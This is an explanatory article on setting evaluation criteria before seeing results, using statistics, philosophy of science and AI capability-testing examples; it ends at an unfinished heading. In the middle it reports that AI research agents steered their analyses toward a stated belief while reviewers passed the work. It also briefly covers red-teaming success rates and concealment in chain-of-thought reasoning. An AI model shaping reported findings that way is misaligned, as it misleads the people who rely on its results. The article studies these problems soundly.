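# Fixing evaluation criteria in advance in AI safety research and training

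## What it means to fix a criterion in advance

People who test or train artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide what counts as dangerous, correct, broken or honest. A criterion consists of the measure, the pass mark and the scoring rule they use to judge a result. They can set it before or after they see the result, and researchers in psychology, medicine and, more recently, AI safety have argued over how much the order matters.

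Suppose a team at an AI company wants to know whether a new language model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The team gives the model a set of questions about rescuing failed laboratory experiments, and the model answers 48% correctly. Nobody wrote down beforehand what score would be alarming. The company plans to release the model in two weeks, and someone on the team must now say in writing whether 48% is cause for concern.

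*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities and illustrates it with invented passages from company reports. In one passage, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. In another, written for a different test, a panel of eight biosecurity experts has agreed that scores from 45% to 65% suggest a moderately concerning level of ability. A score of 48% would be reassuring by the first criterion and worrying by the second, though each criterion is reasonable for its own test. A team that chooses its rationale after seeing a 48% could defend either conclusion, and will struggle to tell whether it chose because of the argument or because of the release date.

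### What a team can fix

The exercise in this example is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Often nobody reads the answers one by one. In automated evaluations, a repeatable method scores each item without direct human judgement, and the scorer is often another language model, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). This page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduces guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The judge is the person, program or model that applies a criterion.

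The measure includes the version of the model and the elicitation as well as the list of questions. Elicitation is testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance. They may rewrite prompts, supply tools such as a web browser, train the model further on similar tasks, or generate several answers and keep the best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In the invented results that McCaslin and colleagues use, one model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software around it, a larger resource limit and the best of five answers. If the pass mark were 60%, the choice of elicitation would determine whether the model reached it.

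The scoring rule, which turns answers into a number, leaves just as much room for choice. The same imaginary model that averages 47.3% scores 68.8% in its best run. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the maximum may deserve extra weight for dangerous capabilities, since a single harmful answer could have serious consequences. If a team sets a threshold of 60% without specifying whether it applies to the average or the best run, it can still decide after seeing the scores whether the model reached it.

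A pass mark can also take account of chance. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI agents that do research. Before the run, the auditors register the smallest improvement worth having, written δ_min. The agent's final product, A\*, passes this stage only if

LCB[μ(A\*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ_min

where b is the baseline product, μ is average usefulness over the registered set of cases, and LCB is the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the gain. Take a δ_min of 3 points. An agent that beats the baseline by 5 points, with a lower bound of 1, fails. Its improvement may be real, but the evidence does not show that it is large enough to matter.

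Fixing a criterion also means fixing the consequence, which is the claim or action that follows from each outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) recorded the wording of its eventual claims in the same file as its thresholds, with a separate text for failure. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and each failure shaped the next stage. In another STREAM example, a developer lists five conditions, including an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices can do with the model's help. If three of the five hold, the model moves up a risk tier.

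Fixing a criterion in advance does not require a forecast. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates predicting which way a result will go, which clarifies a theory, from stating how one will analyse the data, which clarifies how the evidence came about. The team in the example could fix its whole analysis without any idea of what the model will score, or predict failure and still leave every analytic choice open.

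### When, and who can check

Fixing a criterion in advance, or ex ante commitment, means setting it before seeing the results it will be used to judge, in a form that others can check. The best-known example is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses before they see the data. Analyses specified in that record are called confirmatory, and those devised or changed after seeing the data are called exploratory.

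"In advance" can refer to several moments. A team may write its criterion after the model has answered but before anyone has read the answers, or before running the model at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, goes back further, with a question about whether the developers of a test published a verifiable plan before they built it.

The timing matters more with language models than it did in psychology. A psychologist who has not yet recruited participants has no data to look at, but a researcher using a released language model can run an analysis twenty times, keep the version that works, and then "preregister" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes committing before the model exists. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, registers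 them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first qualifying model released. The rule must be exact enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release.

They tried this on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In one, models labelled peer reviews from 2020 as human-written or AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share of AI text is presumably zero, and a set-up counted as "hacked" if it labelled 3% or more as AI-generated. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days with no diet in between, so the second day should come out lower in calories about half the time, and the threshold for a hack was 53%. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, a set-up that produced the false result on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In the preregistered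 test, six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the preceding model failed on the next. That test covered only one new model, and about a quarter of the hacks in the larger comparison survived, but the results are evidence that it is hard to game a model that has not been built yet.

Outsiders also need a way to confirm when the criteria were fixed. The glossary of FORRT, a network for training in open research, describes a preregistration as a time-stamped document, typically held by an independent party, that lets others see what changed later. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered four criteria with the public registry OSF at 00:36 on 1 October 2026 and an amendment at 15:31 the same day, both before the predictions they were to judge. *Located but Not Releasable* used a hash of its criteria file instead. A hash is a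 short string calculated from a file's contents, and editing the file would almost certainly change it. It exposes tampering only if someone other than the author can confirm when the author recorded it.

Publishing a detailed account of a weapons-related evaluation is sometimes unwise because it may help someone who intends harm. McCaslin and colleagues accept a confidential filing with a credible third party, such as a government institute, instead. To earn full credit under their standard, a report must also state whether its authors set the score ranges before or after running the evaluation.

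### Practices that resemble it

Fixing criteria in advance differs from blinding, which hides something about the candidate from the judge. The usual example of blinding is orchestras that audition players behind a screen. Albiston (2012), in *Empirically-Based Search Practices*, lists research on these auditions next to a study of fixed criteria, Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In that study, participants choosing between male and female applicants redefined the job's requirements to suit the applicant of the favoured gender. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. Judges can use either remedy without the other, so a jury that can't see the players may still have no settled idea of good playing.

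A held-out test set consists of questions that developers keep from the model, and out of their own tuning, until the final test, so that the score doesn't reflect practice on the same items. Li's study shows that this protection can weaken even when the criteria are fixed in advance. Its four criteria were set before the released model made any test predictions, but an earlier model had already been run on the same 1,218 test items, and those results informed three design choices for the new model. Li disclosed all three in the amendment. Conversely, a team may use new questions but decide what score counts as a pass only after running the test.

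In a registered report, the journal also commits in advance. Reviewers assess the question and methods, usually before the researchers collect any data, and the journal accepts a good plan in principle. FORRT's *Registered Report* describes a second review, in which reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan, regardless of whether the results are exciting. This removes much of the researchers' reason to want a striking result, which ordinary preregistration does not do.

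AI governance relies heavily on promises to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines if-then commitments as agreements or rules that specify what someone must do when predefined conditions are met. Many of them refer to a capability threshold, a predefined level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Such a promise can be made before its criterion is fixed. The AI Security Institute has described a negotiated text that singled out chemical and biological capabilities and the evasion of human oversight, while officials still had to work out specific thresholds. A signatory to such a text knows what it must prevent but not yet which test score would show that it had failed. A criterion can also exist without a promise. "Below 60% is strong evidence that the skill is absent" is a rule for interpreting a score, and it obliges nobody to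 delay a release.

### Bending a criterion, with and without intent

Post-hoc rationalization is choosing or adjusting a criterion or reason to fit a conclusion already reached. Some of it is fraud. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. Thomas and colleagues imagine a researcher who rewords the instructions to a language model until it reports that a diet works, then publishes only the last version.

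Most people who reinterpret a result do so in good faith. Someone who sees a model score 48% may recall that the questions were multiple choice and therefore easy, and conclude that the model is weak. Had it scored 70%, the same person might have recalled, just as sincerely, that textbook questions are a poor guide to laboratory work. *Garden of forking paths* (Azevedo and Elsherif) distinguishes deliberate manipulation from forking paths, the many defensible choices that researchers would have made differently had the data been different, and notes that both can have the same effect on the results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) points to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one expected an outcome all along.

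A researcher who privately notes a criterion before seeing the results can reread the note later to correct their memory if it has shifted. The note doesn't prevent cheating, because a dishonest researcher can write it after seeing the results and backdate it. Committing to a criterion guards against cheating only as well as outsiders can verify when the commitment was made.

### Training, red teaming and written reasoning

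In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, developers use criteria to change the model as well as to measure it. The model attempts a task, a judge scores the complete attempt, called a rollout, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judge may check an answer against a known solution or apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "cites the right statute, 3 points". A poor pass mark in an evaluation makes a report misleading, but a poor rubric in training changes the model itself, because thousands of rollouts push it towards whatever the rubric rewards.

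In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge scores as successful, so the rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment. This suits some kinds of red teaming better than others. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes some testers who probe pre-specified steps of a scenario, and others who start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. The second group can't list every success in advance, because they are trying to discover behavior they haven't anticipated.

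Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read these steps for signs of bad intent or hidden shortcuts. Their value for that purpose depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what determined the answer. Researchers can't judge faithfulness from the text alone, so they need an indirect test, and they must decide what pattern of answers would count as concealment.

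### The case for each order

Those who favour fixing criteria early argue from incentives. Evaluators work under commercial deadlines, and McCaslin and colleagues note that some safety teams have had only hours or days to consider results before a release. The people who interpret a score often work for the company that wants to sell the model. Under such pressure, even honest staff who have not fixed a criterion will tend to settle on the one that causes least trouble, and an outsider who sees only the final report cannot tell that this happened. Outsiders can hold the company to a pass mark if it was recorded and dated in advance.

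The opposing intuition is that people know too little to write a good criterion before they have seen any results. Graders often discover what they want from an answer only by grading a few, which researchers call criteria drift. Testers learn from transcripts when a model failed because of a broken tool or a badly worded instruction. The AI Security Institute aims to define in advance which results lie above a threshold, but it also expects to keep revising its evaluations and risk models in light of each other. McCaslin and colleagues likewise let authors change a registered interpretation when new factors come to light, as long as they acknowledge the change.

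Suppose the team with the 48% had registered 60% as the level of concern on a test of 100 questions. Someone rereads the answers and finds 13 that the answer key wrongly marked as mistakes, so the corrected score is 61%. If the team kept to the registered key, it would report a reassuring score that it knew was false. But it found the errors only because someone chose to reread the answers after a welcome result, when there was little reason to look. Had the first score been 61%, the whole team would have been searching for answers that the key wrongly marked as correct.

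## How choices made after seeing results produce false findings

If a team rechecks its answer key only after a bad score, the mistakes it leaves uncorrected will tend to favor good scores, even though the team has done nothing dishonest. Gelman and Loken (2013) explained in *The garden of forking paths* how this happens in psychology, where researchers usually hope to find an effect. Their argument also applies to tests of AI systems, where testers often hope not to find one.

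### One analysis, run once

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a test for an effect that doesn't exist should give a false positive about one time in twenty. But that rate depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with different data, so it no longer applies if other data would have led to another test.

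Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. A researcher can run the only test available, or pick one test from many and register it before seeing the data. Both keep the false-positive rate at 5%. A researcher can also run many tests and report the best, which Gelman and Loken call fishing, or run a single test chosen based on the data. Psychologists facing criticism tended to reply, truthfully, that they had run only one analysis. That answers a charge of fishing, but the data may still have influenced which analysis they ran.

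In one of their invented examples, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on math problems depending on whether the problems concern health care or the military. Suppose there is no such effect. The researcher plots the results, sees a larger gap among men than among women, and tests only the men, on the theory that men are more ideological. If the gap had been larger among women, the researcher would have tested only the women, on the theory that women are more sensitive to context. If the two groups are equal in size and spread, the test comes out significant in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of such studies. Testing both groups and reporting the more significant result would give the same rate. If the researcher had picked the group by tossing a coin, the rate would have been 5%.

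Real cases are harder to spot because every choice has a precedent. Gelman and Loken discuss a study in which the psychologists Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy told critics they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but pointed out that the hypothesis left several choices open. Beall and Tracy could have counted only red or only pink. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they treated as fertile, with all other days, while a health website gave the fertile days as 10 to 17. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Researchers could have adopted either rule after seeing the data and sincerely described it as standard practice.

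Gelman and Loken reject the objection that it is unfair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran. They argue that a p-value is a claim about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what they would have done with such data. They have more sympathy for a researcher who says that a paper should report what was found, and that if only pink had stood out, the paper would rightly have been about pink. But that researcher has given up the p-value as evidence, and must argue from the size of the effect and how plausible it was to begin with. Gelman and Loken also say that multiple possible comparisons would matter little with large effects, large samples and precise measurements, and that a finding may still be true even if the analysis was chosen after seeing the data.

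*Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* recommends analysing data in different ways and learning from all the results, and treats choosing just one as the mistake. The choice of analysis can greatly change the findings. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reran a published study in 3,072 defensible ways, and only six reproduced its results.

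### P-hacking and HARKing

P-hacking means running many analyses on the same data and reporting only those that reach significance. A p-hacker has seen the unfavourable results and left them out, whereas a researcher on a forking path may never have seen any. P-hackers may not think they are cheating. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), who coined the term, recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants to get a significant result. They regarded it as a minor offence until they simulated the consequences.

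HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first (*HARKing*, 1998). Suppose a team tests a model on twenty kinds of cyberattack, finds that it does well on one, and writes up the study as if it had been about that one from the start. The score may be correct and the statistics faultless, but readers can't tell that the team had nineteen other chances to find a high score.

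Rubin divides the practice into three types. The first, constructing a new hypothesis from the results and presenting it as a prior one, is never acceptable in Rubin's view. The second, taking a hypothesis word for word from the published literature after seeing the results, is always acceptable. The third, leaving out a hypothesis the researcher held beforehand, is acceptable only if the study tested it poorly and it has no bearing on the conclusions. Always allowing researchers to borrow from the literature seems too generous where the literature is large, because the choice of which hypothesis to borrow may depend on the new data even though the hypothesis itself doesn't.

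### How fast the errors add up

If a researcher runs k independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 23% for five independent tests and 64% for twenty. Most analytic choices produce overlapping tests, so trying several raises the chance by less. Two tests that always agree have the same 5% chance as one.

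Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the rate of false positives that realistic, overlapping choices produce. For each set of choices, they simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, usually with 20 participants per group, and counted how often at least one permitted analysis gave a significant result.

| Choice left open | False positives at p < 0.05 |
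|---|---|
| Which of two related outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome measure and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome measure, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

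The three tests in the top row would have given a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they had been independent. They overlapped, because the two measures were correlated at 0.5 and the third test used their average, so the rate was 9.5%. Even with such overlap, a researcher with all four freedoms was more likely than not to find an effect that didn't exist.

The 60.7% figure is for a researcher who uses every freedom fully in every study, so it isn't an estimate of how much of the published literature was false. However, the simulation left out many common choices, such as excluding participants or measuring more than two outcomes. Checking the data more often also raises the false positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 participants per group, tests again after adding each participant to each group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the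 time.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group appeared nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The finding was false, since a song can't change anyone's date of birth, but the write-up looked like an ordinary psychology paper.

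### When the convenient finding is "no danger"

These examples all concern false positives, because psychologists had more to gain from finding an effect than from finding none. In a safety test, the convenient result is often that the model can't do something dangerous. When a company wants to release a model, choices made after seeing the results therefore tend to make the model look safer than it is. A researcher who studies deception in AI, however, may get more attention for finding it.

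Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tasks and counts it as safe if it solves fewer than 10. The model's true success rate is 25%, so it should fail. On average it will solve 12.5 tasks, but luck moves the number up and down. The chance that it solves 9 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(50−i) ≈ 0.164, summing from i = 0 to 9

Even with fixed scoring, the model passes by luck about 16% of the time. That is three times the false-positive rate psychologists nominally allow.

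Now let the evaluator choose among five independent, defensible scorings. The chance that at least one gives a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.164)^5 ≈ 0.59

The dangerous model passes about 59% of the time when the evaluator tries all five scoring methods. It still passes about 30% of the time when the evaluator accepts the first score if it is reassuring and tries one alternative if it is alarming. Each report would describe one scoring method and give a good reason for it.

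Five scorings of the same 50 answers would not be fully independent, because most judges would agree about most answers. If luck were the only problem, the true figure would be between 16% and 59%, and closer to 59% if each option involved running the model again. But some options also shift the score. For example, a strict judge that rejects one in five correct solutions lowers the model's apparent success rate to 20%, giving it a 44% chance of passing on that scoring alone.

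A longer test makes lucky passes less likely but does little to correct for a judge that is too strict. With 200 tasks and the same 20% pass mark, the model passes by luck about 4% of the time, or 19% if researchers can choose among five independent scorings. With the strict judge, the model still passes nearly half the time.

Simmons and colleagues came to see very small samples as a warning sign, because studies that small can't consistently produce significant results without p-hacking or implausible luck. A reassuring result from a careless AI safety test has no comparable warning sign, because a broken tool or a poor prompt lowers the score without anyone searching for a favourable analysis.

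### The forks in a test of a language model

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about thirty choices that researchers can make after seeing what a model does. Six of them arise in almost any capability test:

- **The prompt.** A tester can keep rewording the instructions, or stop as soon as the score looks right.
- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer.
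- **Attempts.** A model that solves a task on 25% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 76% of the time.
- **Exclusions.** If a model solves 9 of 50 tasks and refuses 10, its success rate is 18% with refusals counted as failures and 22.5% with refusals left out. A pass mark of 20% falls between them.
- **The judge.** Testers can switch to another judge or reword its instructions.
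- **The model version.** Developers may have several versions of a model, trained to different stages or with different safeguards.

Even with only two reasonable options for each of six choices, there are 64 possible tests. Vaccaro argues that the problem is worse than in psychology because these tests are cheap to run, whereas recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions a psychologist can try. Another run of a language model may take seconds and cost pennies, and published papers seldom mention abandoned versions. To prevent this kind of search, Thomas and colleagues propose registering a test before the next model exists.

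To show how widely conclusions can vary, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used. The models' scores ranged from below zero, which means the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences between models and questions. But a researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a sign that the finding is robust.

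*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the wording of the instructions given to a language model judge. Six models answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the judge assessed the answers using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. If a developer had required a rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed with three of the versions and failed with nine.

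Not every result changed this much. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 percentage points. Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive category, with a swing of 39.6 points, while chemical and biological requests moved by 4.3 points around an average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with the judge's, so the experiment can't show which wording was right, but it does show that a harmful-response rate means little without the exact instructions given to the judge.

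### Measured error rates

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" for cases where a researcher's choices in setting up a large language model (LLM) lead to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, and the researchers used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

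An honest researcher who picked a reasonable set-up at random would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% of the time with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. With GPT-4o, the most reliable of the 18 models, the researcher would have found a false positive for 26% of the hypotheses with no effect and missed 32% of the real effects.

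Someone who deliberately chose the model and prompt to get a particular result could reach false conclusions far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 98.1% of those with a real effect, at least one combination hid it, and for 68.3% at least one reversed its direction. Using only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to 69.7% and 68.1%. For safety testing, where language models routinely label answers as harmful or harmless, it is more worrying that real effects are so easy to hide. Baumann and colleagues did not study dangerous capabilities, however.

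LLM hacking differs from p-hacking because the researcher changes the prompt or model, and therefore the data that go into the analysis, rather than the analysis itself. A reviewer could check every statistical step and find nothing wrong. A researcher can also adjust the labels and then the analysis, so the two problems can add up.

Some of the errors occurred where human labels gave a p-value near 0.05. In those cases, a few different labels could change whether the result was significant, and false positives approached 70%. The models are now old, and better ones will make fewer labelling mistakes. In the Llama family, the error rate fell from 50% to 37% between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only to 32% at 70 billion. Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an accuracy score of 93% did so half the time, possibly because the mistakes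 weren't spread evenly between the groups being compared.

AI agents can now make these analytic choices too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report, so it could search far more widely than Gelman and Loken's researcher, who runs a single test.

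Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing effects. Their estimates differed by 0.020 on average, 72% of the gap among human research teams with opposing views on immigration. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, a gap of 0.008 remained. According to the agents' logs, the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. One agent then read a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed a similar estimate to differences between countries and added controls. The gap widened over the rounds, and again when the agents chose what to report.

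Reviewers could not reliably catch this from the finished analyses. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most human experts on each panel passed 31 of a sample of 40. Miao and colleagues also fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, but similar gaps remained, presumably because the agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the statistical model.

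## Whether the timing of a criterion matters in itself

Miao and colleagues' agents diverged because they chose their analyses after seeing results, yet reviewers passed most of the finished work. It is not obvious why an analysis that looks sound should count for less because the researcher thought of it after seeing the results. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the nineteenth century, under the heading of prediction versus accommodation. A theory predicts a fact if nobody used that fact to build it, and accommodates it otherwise.

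The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what supports the hypothesis, so a lucky guess is no better supported for having come before the data.

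Applied to evaluation criteria, the argument for committing early has three premises:

1. Someone who picks a criterion after seeing a result can pick it because the result meets it.
2. A result judged in this way would have passed whatever it was.
3. A test that no result could have failed gives no support to the claim it tests.

If all three premises hold, passing a late criterion has no value as evidence. The philosopher Ronald Giere reached the same conclusion about theories in 1984. He argued that facts used to construct a hypothesis can't be evidence for it, because they never had a chance of refuting it. All three premises have critics.

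### How much freedom a theory leaves

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a test's power to tell a true theory from a false one depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory. In a passage that Lakens (2025) quotes, they hold that theories determine which comparisons are necessary. A researcher with a theory that specific would make the same comparison before or after seeing the data. If the theory is too vague to determine the comparison, registering one of the many it allows won't make it less vague. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead to better theories.

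For example, the Sun-centred theory of the planets leaves little freedom in explaining why Mars sometimes seems to reverse its course across the sky. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, Mars must appear to do this whenever the Earth overtakes it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add a smaller circle to the planet's path and adjust it until it fitted the observations. The philosopher John Worrall concludes that the reversals support the Sun-centred theory far more strongly, although astronomers knew of them long before Copernicus. He judges the support by whether the theorist needed the fact to set an adjustable part of the theory, not by when the fact became known.

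Evaluators have no theory this strict for deciding what score on a laboratory troubleshooting test means that a model could help someone make a weapon. The pass marks in McCaslin and colleagues' invented reports rest instead on undergraduates' scores and experts' opinions. Psychologists' theories are often loose too, as Gelman and Loken's example of fertility and red clothing showed. Szollosi and colleagues may be right that late choices do no harm where theory is strong, but it isn't strong in capability testing. Their other point fully applies there, because a pass mark of 60% is still arbitrary if the team that registered it had no reason for choosing 60%.

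### What "whatever it was" means

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, found an ambiguity in the second premise. Suppose a teacher averages a class's scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and concludes that the class mean is 1,100. The teacher would have reached a conclusion that fitted the scores whatever they were, but would not have concluded that the mean was 1,100 if it had been something else. Giere's argument does not account for the fact that a procedure that always produces a conclusion to fit the data may still be very unlikely to produce a false one.

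Mayo's own requirement is severity, meaning that a claim must pass a test it would probably have failed had it been false. Her post *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), on her blog Error Statistics, gives the example of police who search a DNA database for a match to a criminal's sample. They have no suspect until the search produces one, so the same match both suggests the hypothesis and supports it. The match is still good evidence because false matches are extremely rare. If the database holds a million innocent people and the test wrongly matches one person in a billion, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%. If it wrongly matches one in a million, the chance is 63%, and the match alone is poor evidence.

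In 1959, the statistician Leslie Kish described a study of child-rearing in which researchers looked for links between many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some would probably have been correlated even if no early experience had any effect. An investigator who picked out the strongest links afterwards would have had something to report either way.

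Evaluators often face a similar choice when they decide which results to leave out. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of results supported the prediction and a third did not. The astronomers discarded the third because they decided that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate, since the photographs themselves were good evidence of the damage. The philosopher Robert Hudson has argued from the historical record that there were reasons to doubt the astronomers' explanation.

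An evaluator who excludes ten failed runs because the logs show that the model's browser crashed can make much the same defence, provided they also checked the successful runs for crashes. They cannot make it if they excluded the runs because the tasks seemed unrepresentative.

Readers can sometimes recognise a bad late choice from its content alone. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gained weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A reader can see that this is a patch without knowing when it was proposed. Peter Lipton used such cases to explain why accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, arouses suspicion. He added that scientists are poor judges of their own patches. Someone who has just rescued a theory may sincerely find the repair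 natural, so knowing that it was made to fit existing data is a useful warning.

A reader cannot detect some other late choices from the finished report alone. In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, Choi imagines a paper that reports 20 coin flips alternating strictly between heads and tails. The preregistered plan was for 35 flips, and the full sequence has no pattern, but the researcher left out the 15 flips that spoiled the alternation.

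### The Bayesian objection

On the simple Bayesian view, evidence e changes the odds on a hypothesis H according to how much more probable e is if H is true than if it is false:

new odds on H = old odds on H × P(e | H) / P(e | not-H)

This formula does not depend on when anyone thought of H or of a criterion for judging it. Suppose H is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and that models without the skill have a 6% chance of scoring exactly 48 out of 100, while models with it have a 2% chance. A score of 48 then triples the odds that the model lacks the skill, whether the team wrote its pass mark last year or an hour ago. Colin Howson objected to Giere on similar grounds. He argued that a hypothesis has a fixed content, and a given fact either contradicts it or does not. In his view, an experiment can have a chance of refuting a hypothesis, but it makes no sense to say this of its actual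 result.

This is correct for a reader who has the score and knows what scores to expect from each kind of model. Many readers of safety reports have only the announcement that the model passed, and the probability of that announcement depends on how the team chose its criterion. In the example from the previous section, a dangerous model passed a fixed scoring rule about 16% of the time, and passed at least one of five independent rules about 59% of the time. Suppose a safe model passes any one rule 95% of the time, and so almost always passes at least one of the five. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts from even odds should be about 85% confident that the model is safe after learning that it passed a fixed rule. If the team would have tried all five rules and reported a pass on any of them, the reader should be only about 63% confident. The date when the criterion was fixed matters here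 because it shows the reader which procedure produced the announcement.

The timing of a claim can also be evidence about the person who made it. Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly calls 99 coin flips in advance and then calls heads for the hundredth. The chance of getting all 99 right by luck is about one in 600 billion billion billion. Even if only one person in a billion had a reliable way of calling flips, this person almost certainly has one, and the hundredth call deserves trust. Someone else watches the 99 flips, writes down the results and adds "heads" for the hundredth. Both people have stated the same theory, but the second person's last call is no better than a guess.

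Marc Lange then changed one detail, so that the 99 flips alternated strictly between tails and heads. Now the two people's forecasts for the hundredth flip seem about equally good, because anyone can see the pattern that supports them. By the same reasoning, it matters less when a pass mark was set if a reader can see a good reason for it.

Mayo and the Bayesians still disagree about whether a stopping rule matters to a reader who has all the data. Suppose a team keeps giving a model new tasks and stops as soon as its success rate looks reassuring. Many Bayesians would interpret the results exactly as if the team had planned that number of tasks from the start. Mayo replies that the evidence looks just as strong to a Bayesian, even though stopping this way raises the chance of reaching that strength of evidence wrongly. Richard Royall, whose view was close to the Bayesian one, accepted that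 the risk of misleading evidence matters when planning a study, but thought it irrelevant to interpreting the results. Someone who agrees with Royall can still favour registering a stopping rule as a way to plan a good test, but can't discount the data because the team broke the rule.

### Fitting the noise

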